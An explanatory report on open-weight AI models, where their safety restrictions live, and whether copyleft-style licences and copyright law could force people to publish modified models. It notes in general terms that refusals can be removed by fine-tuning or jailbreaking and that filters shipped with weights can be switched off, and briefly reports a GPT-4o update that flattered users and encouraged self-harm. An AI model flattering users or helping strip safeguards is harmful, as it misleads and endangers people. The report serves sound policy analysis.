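# Safety restrictions on open-weight AI models, and rules that would require modified models to be published

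## What a model is made of and how developers restrict it

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and change, because its developer has released its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have released such models. Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud or weapons, but anyone who has the weights can train it further. Some licences and proposals would require anyone who modifies a model to publish the result. The idea comes from copyleft, a licence condition that requires anyone who distributes a modified work to offer it, with its source, on the same terms.

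Together, these two facts may create a problem. If people who modify models have to publish them, people who want to get around a developer's safety restrictions may find the means already available. How serious the problem is depends first on what a model consists of and where its restrictions are.

### The parts of a model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers forward. The architecture is the plan of that network, including how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how the units connect. The weights are the strengths of those connections, and without trained weights the network produces gibberish. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes,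 over billions or trillions of examples.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger one has 36 layers and 116.8 billion weights, fits in a file of about 65 gigabytes, and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Training it took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about 240 years on a single chip, but a user can download the finished file in an afternoon.

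Developers usually don't release two other parts, the training code and the training data. The training code is the software that feeds examples to the network and adjusts the weights, along with all its settings. The training data is the examples themselves. OpenAI did not release the training text for gpt-oss, but described it in a few lines as trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, minus material that its filters caught as harmful, especially in biosecurity.

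Someone who has a model's architecture, its weights and a little code for running them can use and adjust the model, but needs more than these to rebuild it. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) compare a set of weights to a baked cake, because nobody can confidently work out the ingredients and method from the finished product. They argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2, one of the company's open-weight models, to build something like its much better successor, Llama 3, because Meta did not release the training data. A model's architecture, weights, training code and information about its training data together make up its blueprint, which is everything a person needs to run, rebuild or change it.

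### Degrees of openness

Developers can release all, some or none of a model's components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, but arguments about publication mostly depend on the differences between hosted, open-weight and open-source models.

A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or by sending requests over the internet. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes such a product as a hidden procedure. It may include more than one model, and processing steps before and after the model, but the user sees only the text that comes out. A provider can let customers adapt a hosted model to their own needs, as OpenAI has done with GPT-5, without giving them the weights.

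The same paper defines an open-weight release as one that includes the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 are examples. People often loosely call these models "open source", although the training code and data are normally missing.

Strictly speaking, open source requires more than published weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written an Open Source AI Definition. It grants everyone the freedom to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. So that people can use these freedoms in practice, the definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the data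 detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI does not require developers to release all their training data. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains this with the example of medical AI, where a hospital may be allowed to train on patient records but not to share them. Developers must share the data they legally can and describe the rest. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that this compromise remains contested, and reserves the label "fully open source" for releases that include the training data itself. When volunteers checked models against the Initiative's definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms.

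The definition allows a licence to require that modified versions be released on the same terms as the original, so copyleft is compatible with it. It also requires the freedom to use a system "for any purpose", so a licence that bans harmful uses is unlikely to qualify. Nobel and colleagues make the same point about the older software definition, which Meta's list of forbidden uses for Llama 3.2 breaches. The Initiative treats responsible use as a separate discussion, which includes government regulation.

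Not everyone can run every published model, though. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running the largest version of Llama 3.1 on one's own hardware takes at least eight top-end processors, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Renting machines in the cloud is often easier. By contrast, a small model derived from DeepSeek R1, with 8 billion weights, runs on a personal computer.

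### How people modify a model

The most common way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. Nobel and colleagues imagine an engineer who trains a general-purpose model on the lyrics of Stephen Sondheim's musicals until it writes in his style. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not its architecture. It costs far less than training from scratch, so a hobbyist or a small firm can afford it. The result is sometimes a full new set of weights and sometimes a small file of adjustments that works only with the original model.

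Merging means combining the weights of two or more related models, such as one fine-tuned on legal documents and one on French, in the hope of getting a single model with some of the abilities of both. It needs no new training examples. Editing means changing selected weights directly to alter a particular fact or behaviour.

Each of these produces a modified model, which some licences call a derived model. It is less clear whether quantization and distillation do. Quantization shrinks the file by storing the weights with fewer digits, which changes nearly every number but ideally has little effect on the model's behaviour. Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, so the student gains some of the teacher's skill without containing any of its weights. A rule that requires people to publish modified models has to specify whether it covers quantized and distilled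 models.

Several people may also modify a model in turn. One might fine-tune it, another might merge it with a different model, and a third might fine-tune the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that open-weight models often go through many such stages, often across several jurisdictions, and that this makes it harder to work out who is accountable for any harm.

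### Built-in and service-side restrictions

A developer has two quite different ways to stop a chatbot from writing a text message that appears to come from a bank and asks the recipient to confirm a password.

A developer can train the model to decline. After the first, very large round of training, developers train the model further to give some kinds of answer and avoid others. With enough of this training, the model refuses the bank request. This is called a built-in restriction. It exists only in the weights, which also hold the model's grammar and general knowledge, so it is copied whenever they are.

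The provider of a hosted model can also stop the message without relying on the model. An input filter can block the request before the model receives it, and if the request gets past that filter, an output filter can withhold the finished message. The provider's monitoring may detect somebody who sends fifty variations of the request, and the provider may then close their account. Identity checks make it harder for them to return under another name. These service-side restrictions operate outside the model and depend on users reaching it through the provider.

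The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes much the same distinction between "model-based" defences and "scaffolding-based" ones such as content filters, and puts measures like identity checks in a separate, procedural group. Providers of hosted models tend to use several kinds at once, because each fails some of the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *Second Key Update* (2025) that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still bypassed safeguards about half the time.

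When someone downloads the weights and runs them privately, the service-side restrictions no longer apply. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, lists these restrictions: identity checks on users, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. According to the paper, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies. A developer can package a filter with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that a user who has the model can trivially switch it off.

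The developer also cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, because copies of that model would remain on other people's machines. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

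Open-weight models can still run with service-side restrictions. A company that builds a product on one can add its own filters and account rules, and OpenAI tells businesses that they may need to do so to match the protection in its hosted products. But the company decides whether to add them. When a person runs a private copy, only the built-in restriction remains, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can bypass it through fine-tuning or through jailbreaking, which means wording a request to trick the model into answering.

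### The concern as an argument

Most people who would like a model without refusals could not produce one, but they may not have to. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and release the result for ordinary users to download. An unrestricted version is a modified model whose built-in restrictions have been removed or greatly weakened. People can already share such versions voluntarily. A publication duty is any licence term or law that requires the maker of a modified model to make it available to others.

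A duty to publish modified models could also apply to companies that don't intend to help anyone evade safety restrictions. For example, a security company might fine-tune an open-weight model to discuss cyberattacks frankly, host it on its own servers, and give access only to clients it has vetted. The model's built-in restrictions are deliberately weak, and the company relies on restrictions in the service to prevent misuse. If the duty covered hosted models, the company would have to publish the weights, and others could then run the model without the service's restrictions.

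In *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025) propose a licence that would extend copyleft from open-source training data to the models trained on it. They accept that open-source AI carries a higher risk, especially of direct misuse, and consider their licence viable only alongside regulation of how people use AI.

Set out as an argument, the concern has four premises:

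1. A publication duty would actually bind the people who modify models, including those who would rather keep their work to themselves.
2. What they published would be enough for someone else to escape the restrictions. That depends on which parts of the blueprint the duty covers and which of those parts matter for the purpose.
3. The people who used it would gain something they could not already get from existing models or by other means. Researchers call this added danger the marginal risk of a release.
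4. The control that the developer, or whoever else restricted the model, lost in the process was worth keeping.

The argument depends on all four premises. The first is largely a question of law, the second and third need experiments and measurement, and the fourth is about who should have authority over a model after others have changed it. The following sections examine them in order, starting with the licences that would create the duty.

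## Licences that would require modified models to be published

By default, someone who modifies an open-weight model does not have to share the result. Only a licence or a law can require them to publish it, and most such requirements designed for AI are based on a software licence from 1989.

### Copyleft in ordinary software

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read and change. A program called a compiler then usually translates it into object code, the instructions that a computer runs, which people find very hard to follow. If a company sells only the object code, its customers can use the program but can't realistically repair or adapt it, so they remain dependent on the company.

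In the 1980s the programmer Richard Stallman used copyright to get around this. His GNU General Public License (GPL) lets everyone copy and modify a program, but anyone who distributes a modified version must use the same terms and include the source code. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) calls this a legal hack because it turns a right to forbid copying into a guarantee that copying stays free. A company that doesn't accept these terms has no other permission to distribute the program.

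Handing over a copy triggers the duty. *The Gift that Keeps on Giving* explains that version 2 of the licence, from 1991, applies to anyone who distributes the program or a work derived from it. Version 3, from 2007, instead uses "convey", which covers anything that lets other people make or receive copies. The *GNU General Public License version 3* expressly excludes "mere interaction with a user through a computer network" when no copy is transferred.

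A company can therefore modify a GPL program, use it internally for years and release nothing. The Free Software Foundation, which invented copyleft and publishes the GPL, believes on principle that a licence should leave users free to keep their changes to themselves. *Private Changes* (2018) quotes the foundation's judgement that a stricter licence, the Reciprocal Public License, is nonfree, partly because it requires an organisation to publish any modified version it uses, even privately. Under a GPL-style licence, someone who fine-tuned a model at home and never shared it would not have to publish it, whatever they had trained it to do.

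What counts as "private" is a little unclear. *Private Changes* points out that people naturally talk about distributing a program within a company. If "distribute" has that meaning in version 2, a company might have to give the source code to its own staff.

The GPL generally requires distributors to provide the source code to the people who receive the program, not to the general public, so "publication" is a slightly misleading word for the requirement. But each recipient may pass the source on, so any one of them can make it public.

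The GPL defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". A distributor therefore can't comply by releasing code that is technically readable but useless, such as code with all the names scrambled. Version 3 adds that the source must contain everything needed to generate, install, run and modify the program, including the scripts that control its installation.

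### The network-use clause

The GPL requires source code to be shared only when someone distributes a copy of the program, and this limit mattered more as software moved online. A company could improve a GPL program, run it on its own servers and charge the public for access without sharing its changes, because it never gave anyone a copy. Programmers called this the ASP loophole, after "application service provider", an old name for such companies.

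The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) requires an operator who modifies a covered program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the source of the modified version. Running an unmodified copy doesn't trigger this requirement.

Hatta reports a widespread view that the clause has been only partly successful, because copyright has little force over programs that interact without anyone distributing a copy. Software companies still choose it. The programmer Willison reports in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* that Redis, a popular database, returned to open source under the AGPL in May 2025, and that Elasticsearch, a search engine, had already made a similar move.

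The clause matters a great deal for AI models because many people use fine-tuned models through somebody else's website, and the plain GPL doesn't require the website's operator to publish the weights.

### What the source of a model would be

Nobody writes weights by hand, so their "preferred form for making modifications" isn't obvious. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports no consensus on whether ordinary open-source licences can govern weights at all.

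On one view, model weights resemble object code because they determine what the program does but people can't read them, and the real source is the training code and data. The Free Software Foundation takes roughly this view and considers a machine-learning application free only if its training code and training data are free too. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) similarly concludes that strong copyleft licences such as the GPL would arguably cover the model, the training code and any new data together. Weak copyleft licences, which cover only the parts that someone has changed, would require less. The paper also warns that a developer may have no right to publish some of the data.

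The other, more practical answer is that the weights are the preferred form for a person who fine-tunes a model, because they start from the weights rather than from trillions of words of raw text.

The French consultancy inno3 tries to combine the two in *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses*, a draft revised in June 2026. Copyright holders could attach the note to an existing copyleft licence to explain how they interpret the licence when their software contains a model. Under this interpretation, source includes the architecture, the weights, the training code and settings, instructions for retraining, and either the training data or a description good enough to assemble an equivalent set. But distributors must provide only what they themselves use or hold. A firm that fine-tuned somebody else's model would provide its own training scripts and a description of its own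 examples, but would not have to track down the original developer's. The note does not change the licence, and inno3 accepts that a judge could disagree with the interpretation.

This disagreement affects how much a publication duty would reveal. Under the narrowest reading, users would get only the finished model, while under the broadest they would get nearly everything used to build it, including the training examples that taught it when to refuse.

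### The Fair AI Public License

The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0* avoids some of these arguments by naming models in its text. It is only a few pages long and resembles the AGPL, which users may follow instead.

The licence's definition of "modify" includes any training on a model and combining it with another model. There is no minimum, so an hour of fine-tuning on a few dozen examples counts, as does a merge that uses no new examples. The licence doesn't mention editing or quantization, but both change the weights and seem to fall under the ordinary meaning of "modify".

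"Source code" means the preferred form for making modifications, as in the GPL, and expressly includes models but not the datasets used to train them. A company that fine-tuned a model on confidential documents would therefore have to publish the resulting weights but not the documents.

The definition of "model" covers the weights, optimizer states (the records a training algorithm keeps so that it can resume where it stopped) and any other byproducts of training, including checkpoints (snapshots that developers save during training). It is unclear whether a company has to hand over every checkpoint, because source code includes models only "if applicable". This could matter because a checkpoint saved before a round of safety training lacks any restrictions that round added.

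The network-use clause applies to anyone who modifies the software and lets people interact with it over a network. They must give those users a reasonable way to get the source, such as a download link or a prominent written offer. If users can reach only a derived model, a link to that model is enough. They must release everything under the same licence or one that allows at least as much.

The Fair AI licence also has a term on technological protection measures, the legal name for digital locks. The WIPO Copyright Treaty commits its member countries to act against people who break the locks on copyrighted works, and a company can sometimes sue on that basis. The licence waives this right in advance by stating that neither the software nor anything combined with it counts as such a lock, and it always allows reverse engineering. GPL version 3 has a similar term.

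This term would probably change little for a model's refusals, because laws against breaking digital locks protect works from copying, and a refusal to write phishing messages doesn't protect anything from copying. The term would have more effect on a company that encrypted its modified weights so that they ran only inside its own app, because the company could no longer rely on those laws against someone who broke the encryption.

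The remaining terms are mostly routine, with two exceptions. A company that breaks the publication rules has 30 days after a written notice to fix the breach before its licence ends. The licence also doesn't cover the model's output, which makes it unclear whether it applies to distilled models. A "derived model" is any model "based on" the original, which might include a student model trained on its answers. But the student has learned only from output, which anyone may use freely, so its maker has a decent argument for having no obligations under the licence.

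The text has no exception for a modified model that its maker considers dangerous. The maker can keep the model private, but can't offer it as a service without giving users the weights.

None of the leading open-weight language models that Willison describes is released under the licence. For now, the licence is more useful as a detailed example of a duty to publish modified models than as a description of what most people who modify models must do.

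### Copyleft that starts from the training data

The Contextual Copyleft AI licence, proposed by Shanklin and colleagues at Yale's Digital Ethics Center, would attach to open-source code, whereas the licences above attach to a program or a model. A company that trained a generative model on code under this licence would take on duties for the model, which the licence treats as a derivative work of the code.

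The licence is aimed mainly at companies that take from open-source programmers and give little back. Claudio Novelli, who co-wrote the proposal, told Open Source For You (*Yale Researchers Propose Open Source Rules For Generative AI*) that companies had benefited from open-source code "but their resulting models are not really open". The licence would also discourage openwashing, which means advertising a model as open while keeping important parts closed.

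Open Source For You describes the duty as public disclosure of the model's architecture and training data. Antipov (2026), in *Хватит халявы*, a longer account in Russian, lists the same two items. Neither list includes the weights, which is odd because Shanklin and colleagues describe the licence as extending copyleft to the models themselves, and that would normally mean releasing the weights on the same terms. Without the weights, an outsider would need an enormous computing budget to train a working model from the architecture and dataset.

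The proposed copyleft licence for AI models does not yet have a final text, according to DigiconAsia's *Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models* (2026). It is also unclear whether a single licensed file among millions would trigger the duty to publish. The researchers think the licence is feasible only if training on copyrighted code doesn't count as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

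inno3 has a different objection. A licence that reaches from a piece of code to an entire model may cover far more than the software it came with, and the standard definition of open source doesn't allow a licence to impose conditions on separate works. A contextual licence might therefore not qualify as open source itself.

Similar questions have come up for text and images. Creative Commons, whose licences cover much freely shared writing and photography, has a ShareAlike condition that works like copyleft. It advises developers who train a model on ShareAlike material and then share the model publicly to use the same licence. *Share Alike and ML* examines this idea under EU copyright law and identifies several difficulties, including tracing which works went into a model and dealing with the exceptions that let developers mine text and data.

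Antipov explains why Shanklin and colleagues worry more about misuse of open AI than of ordinary open software. A code library does one job, whereas a generative model can directly write convincing phishing emails or other harmful material. Shanklin and colleagues have in mind regulation such as the EU's ban on AI systems that use hidden, manipulative or deceptive techniques to influence people. The law would limit dangerous uses, while the licence would cover transparency.

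A ban on manipulative uses addresses only part of the concern. It gives the authorities grounds to act against a company that sells a deceptive chatbot, but it does little about someone who runs a downloaded model at home to write scam messages, since that person is already breaking the law. It also wouldn't keep a model with weak refusals off the internet if the licence required its release.

### Reproducible builds as a successor to copyleft

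Hatta thinks all of these schemes are meant to preserve the wrong part of copyleft. In his view, the GPL worked because a program's source determines its object code, so anyone with the source can in principle rebuild the program and check that it matches. He sees the sharing rule as a way to protect that match.

Hatta lists what determines a trained model's behaviour: the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the supporting software, the hardware, and the weights. Someone who receives only one of these can't rebuild the model or confirm that the weights came from the training the developer describes. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades how open a model is. Even if a developer released all 17 components in the framework's top tier, a second training run might not produce the same weights.

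Hatta proposes reproducible builds, a practice developed for ordinary software by projects such as the free operating system Debian. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the declared ingredients gets a bit-for-bit identical result. For AI, Hatta would require developers to specify the exact training data (a description would not be enough), every setting, the state of the training algorithm at each checkpoint, and the hardware. Independent organisations would repeat the training, or at least rerun the model, and publish digital fingerprints of the results. An AI system that modifies itself would have to keep a signed log of each change. Ideally, each modified system would also be reproducible, though Hatta admits that nobody knows how to guarantee this.

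Part of the necessary engineering already exists. Running the same model twice on the same request often gives slightly different answers, because the calculations change with how many requests the server is handling at once. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, fixed this for a model with 8 billion weights and got identical output 1,000 times in a row, but the system ran about 61.5% slower. Another team later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. Repeating an entire training run takes much more work, and Hatta concedes that at 2026 prices it makes no sense to demand it for a model with a trillion weights. He would start with small, specialised models.

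He also has a reason for giving up on rules about code. Copyleft has always depended on rewriting being more work than complying, and for small programs that no longer seems to be true. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who maintains chardet, a tool that works out which character set a text file uses, had an AI agent rewrite it in about five working days, then replaced its copyleft licence with the permissive MIT licence. A comparison found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. Mark Pilgrim, the original author, objected that Blanchard had worked with the old code for a decade, so the rewrite could hardly be independent. When Hatta wrote, nobody had taken the dispute to court. Distillation may offer a similar way around copyleft for weights, at least under a licence that doesn't restrict the model's output.

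Hatta wants outsiders to be able to audit AI systems, and a reproducible model would be easier to check for tampering or hidden behaviour. But his scheme would also disclose more than any of the licences, because an exact list of everything used to make the model includes the safety-training examples and the checkpoints from before the model was trained on them.

### A fine-tuned model behind a website

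Suppose the security company from the previous section, which hosts a model fine-tuned to discuss cyberattacks frankly, sells access through a website to forty clients whose identities it has checked. What it must publish depends on the licence of the model it started from or, for contextual copyleft, the licence of the code it used for training.

| Licence | What the company must offer | Who can claim it |
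|---|---|---|
| MIT | Nothing | Nobody |
| GPL 3 | Nothing, as long as no copy leaves the company | Nobody |
| AGPL 3 | The modified weights, probably its training code, and perhaps its data | The forty clients |
| Fair AI Public License 1.0 | The modified model, but not the training data | The forty clients |
| Contextual copyleft | The architecture and training data, and probably the model, if it trained on code under the licence | Apparently anyone |

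The GPL result would change if the company sent a copy of the model to one client, such as a bank that wanted to run it on its own machines. Sending a copy counts as conveying, so the company would have to provide the source to the bank, but still not to its other clients.

Under the AGPL and the Fair AI licence, the company can't limit the damage by making clients promise to keep the weights secret. The AGPL forbids restrictions beyond those in the licence, and the Fair AI licence requires terms that allow everything it allows. Any of the forty clients can therefore legally post the weights online, and once one does, the company's identity checks no longer protect the model.

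The company could probably keep its account system and content filters private, provided they are separate programs that only pass messages to and from the model, so the published weights would come without them.

Contextual copyleft, by contrast, would depend on whether licensed code was used in training, not on whether the model is hosted. If the company trained its model only on its own reports, and the original developer used no licensed code either, the company would have no obligations under the licence. If licensed code was used, keeping the model on a server would presumably not exempt the company, since the proposal is aimed at closed commercial models. The exact answer would depend on the licence's final text.

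The company also has an easy way out of the AGPL and the Fair AI licence, which is to start from a different model.

### How common these duties are

Many open-weight models are available under licences that don't require modified versions to be published. According to Willison, as of July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen models all used the Apache 2.0 licence, and the models of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, used MIT. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares common licences and shows that Apache 2.0 and MIT both let people copy, modify and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Neither requires them to share source code or use the same terms. Apache 2.0 also includes an explicit patent licence.

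Other leading developers write their own terms, and these mostly protect the developer's business. Companies with monthly revenue above $20 million may not use Mistral's Devstral 2, released in December 2025, or modified versions of it. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. Its licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, goes further. A business that sells access to hosted models and has taken more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If the security company were that big, it might have to negotiate with Moonshot, depending on how the licence defines such a business, but these terms wouldn't make it publish anything.

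Some licences written for AI pass obligations on to later users. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), a study of how licences change as models move into software, describes machine-learning licences as often containing obligations "similar to copyleft". But a licence may require every later version to carry the same conditions, such as a list of forbidden uses, without requiring that version to be published. Even OpenMDW, a licence that accompanies the Model Openness Framework, is permissive, so it does not require modified models to be published.

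Requirements to publish models could still spread through ordinary software. inno3 hopes that projects already under the GPL or AGPL will adopt its note, so that a model built into such a program would come under the program's copyleft terms. inno3's first candidate is Hermine, a licence-checking tool it helps maintain, but Hermine contained no model as of June 2026.

Copyleft duties could also arise, less predictably, from training data. inno3 cites work by Katzy and colleagues, who examined 171 million comments at the top of code files in AI training datasets and found that about 16 million declared a strong copyleft licence. If a court decided that a model is a derivative work of the code it learned from, developers who never chose copyleft might have duties under it. Even then, developers who only host their models would have no such duties for code under the plain GPL.

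## Whether a licence can force publication

A duty to publish modified models matters only if somebody can enforce it. Copyleft relies on copyright for enforcement. A person who breaks the licence's conditions loses permission to copy or change the work, and infringes copyright if they then do either.

A copyleft claim therefore needs a work protected by copyright, an act reserved for the copyright owner (such as copying or adapting the work), and a licence condition that the defendant has broken. Courts have accepted such claims for ordinary software. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites Jacobsen v Katzer, in which an American court treated open-source terms as enforceable copyright conditions, and a 2024 French appeal ruling that awarded substantial damages for breaches of the GPL.

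Even a successful claim doesn't necessarily force a company to publish its modified model. Courts usually respond to infringement by ordering the infringer to stop, to pay damages, or both. A company that would rather keep its model secret can take it offline and pay for past use. In practice, a company has to publish only if it wants to keep using the model, so the duty most affects companies that can't easily switch to another one.

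### Fine-tuning licensed weights

Suppose the security company from the previous sections fine-tuned a model licensed under the Fair AI Public License and sold access to it without offering clients the weights. The company would have copied the original, changed it and ignored the network-use clause. A copyright claim against it would still depend on whether copyright protects the weights, which is uncertain.

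American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office refuses to register purely AI-generated works, and the Supreme Court left that position in place in March 2026 when it declined to hear Thaler v Perlmutter, a dispute over an AI-generated picture (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that the same reasoning probably excludes model weights, because developers choose the data and the training method but an automated process sets the billions of individual values. They add that American copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and that weights are arguably just a procedure for turning an input into an output.

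Weights resemble object code, which copyright protects. Both are long strings of numbers that hardly anyone can read, and somebody who downloads a model copies the whole file, as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights differ because a compiler produces object code from something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of the training data, since developers mostly don't own that data and gathering whatever is on the internet takes little creativity.

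A developer could also write some text, train the model until it memorised the text, and then sue anyone who copied the model for copying the text. Henderson and Lemley think developers are unlikely to try this, because authors are using the same argument against them.

Some people in the open-source world agree that weights fall outside copyright. "It's basically data at that point," Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026). The foundation's model licence, OpenMDW, grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, so users have permission whichever of these turns out to apply. As of August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reported no settled precedent on the question.

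The same licence might bind a company in the EU but not one in the United States, because the EU has a separate right that protects investment in a database, whether or not the database is creative. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right could cover both original and fine-tuned weights. The United States has no equivalent.

If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the developer could still argue that the licence is a contract. But a contract binds only people who agreed to it. A company that accepted the terms on the developer's download page is probably bound, but somebody who got the file elsewhere may never have seen them. Henderson and Lemley add that some American courts refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying when copyright law leaves the material free to copy.

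Distillation makes a contract claim even weaker. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant argues that a licence might bind someone who downloaded a model and used it to train a student model, but would not bind someone who trained the student on answers collected through a website, because that person never accepted the licence. The participant also doubts that such a clause would deter many people, because it is so expensive to prove that one model was distilled from another.

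If copyright protects weights, a publication duty is probably easier to enforce than the usage rules in many AI licences. American courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the copyright permission, and covenants, which are separate promises that a developer can enforce only under contract law. A requirement to publish modified versions is closely tied to the permission to modify, so it looks like a condition. A ban on using the model for medical advice has little to do with copying or modifying, so it looks more like a covenant.

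### Training a new model on copyleft code or text

The problem is different for a developer who trains a model from scratch on copyleft material. Copyright clearly protects a program or an encyclopedia article that a person wrote, but it is uncertain whether training on that work requires permission and whether the finished model counts as a version of it.

In the United States, the first question depends mostly on fair use. If training is fair use, the developer doesn't need the licence and can ignore its conditions, including those of contextual copyleft.

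American courts accepted some fair-use defences in 2025 and rejected others. In Kadrey v Meta, a case brought by authors, the judge accepted Meta's fair-use defence on the evidence presented. In Bartz v Anthropic, the judge accepted that training on books was fair use but objected to the company's store of more than 7 million pirated books. Mills reports that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. In Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence, the court rejected the fair-use defence of a start-up that had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to build a competing product.

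An appeals court has since ruled against Ross as well. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, though copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test how far its reasoning extends. None of these disputes was about copyleft, but they suggest that a programmer would have a better chance against a model that competes with the programmer's own software than against a general chatbot.

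European law starts from a broader right. Even a temporary copy in a computer's memory can require the author's permission in the EU, according to *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, a University of Amsterdam study (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024). But the EU has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. One lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine material for scientific research, and authors can't opt out of it. The other covers everyone, including companies, unless the author has expressly reserved the right, for example in a machine-readable notice.

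These exceptions largely disable ShareAlike, Creative Commons' version of copyleft, because the licence's terms don't apply where a copyright exception covers the use. A company could therefore train on a ShareAlike article without accepting any duty under the licence, if it had lawful access and the author hadn't opted out.

Szkalej and Senftleben suggest that authors could use the opt-out to impose ShareAlike terms on models. They would first reserve their rights, then allow training on condition that the developer released the finished model on those terms. The developer would also have to pass the terms on by contract to everyone who received the model. This could work in principle, but it needs an unbroken series of contracts, and it wouldn't bind a university that relied on the research exception.

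The study also follows the material from collection, preparation and labelling through the training run to the finished model. A curated dataset still contains the original articles, so anyone who shares it must comply with the articles' licence. The finished model usually contains only numbers derived from the articles. Szkalej and Senftleben conclude that, in most cases, licensors therefore can no longer use copyright to impose ShareAlike terms on the model.

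### Whether a model contains copies of its training data

The exception is memorisation, when a model can reproduce parts of its training data. If a model has memorised a protected passage, distributing the model may mean distributing a copy of the passage. EU law sets a low threshold for infringement. Szkalej and Senftleben cite rulings in which an 11-word extract or a two-second sound sample could be enough, depending on what it contained.

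Courts in London and Munich have reached very different conclusions about this. In Getty Images v Stability AI, decided in November 2025, the photo agency Getty argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" of its pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that it took place in Britain. The judge accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held, in a passage quoted by Barry Sookman (2025), that a model that never stored infringing copies isn't an infringing copy merely because its makers exposed the weights to them during training.

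Getty then received permission to appeal. The judge who granted it saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally (Tobitt, 2025). The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

A week after the London judgment, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians. The court held that a model's memorisation of song lyrics can count as reproduction, according to RAUE (2026), the law firm that represented GEMA against the music generator Suno. In July 2026 the same court decided the Suno case, which concerned six songs. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) explains that short, open-ended prompts, some repeated over 100 times, produced recognisable versions of the songs. The court concluded that the model contained them. It also held that the mining exception covers copies needed for analysis but not whole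 works kept in the weights.

The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a copy of the picture or song. The court also considered American fair use and rejected it. It distinguished the Anthropic and Meta cases because nobody had shown that those models closely reproduced the works.

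Neither German ruling is final, because OpenAI has appealed and Suno still can. The EU's highest court is considering memorisation in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable when answers from its chatbot, Gemini, infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges don't have to follow the adviser.

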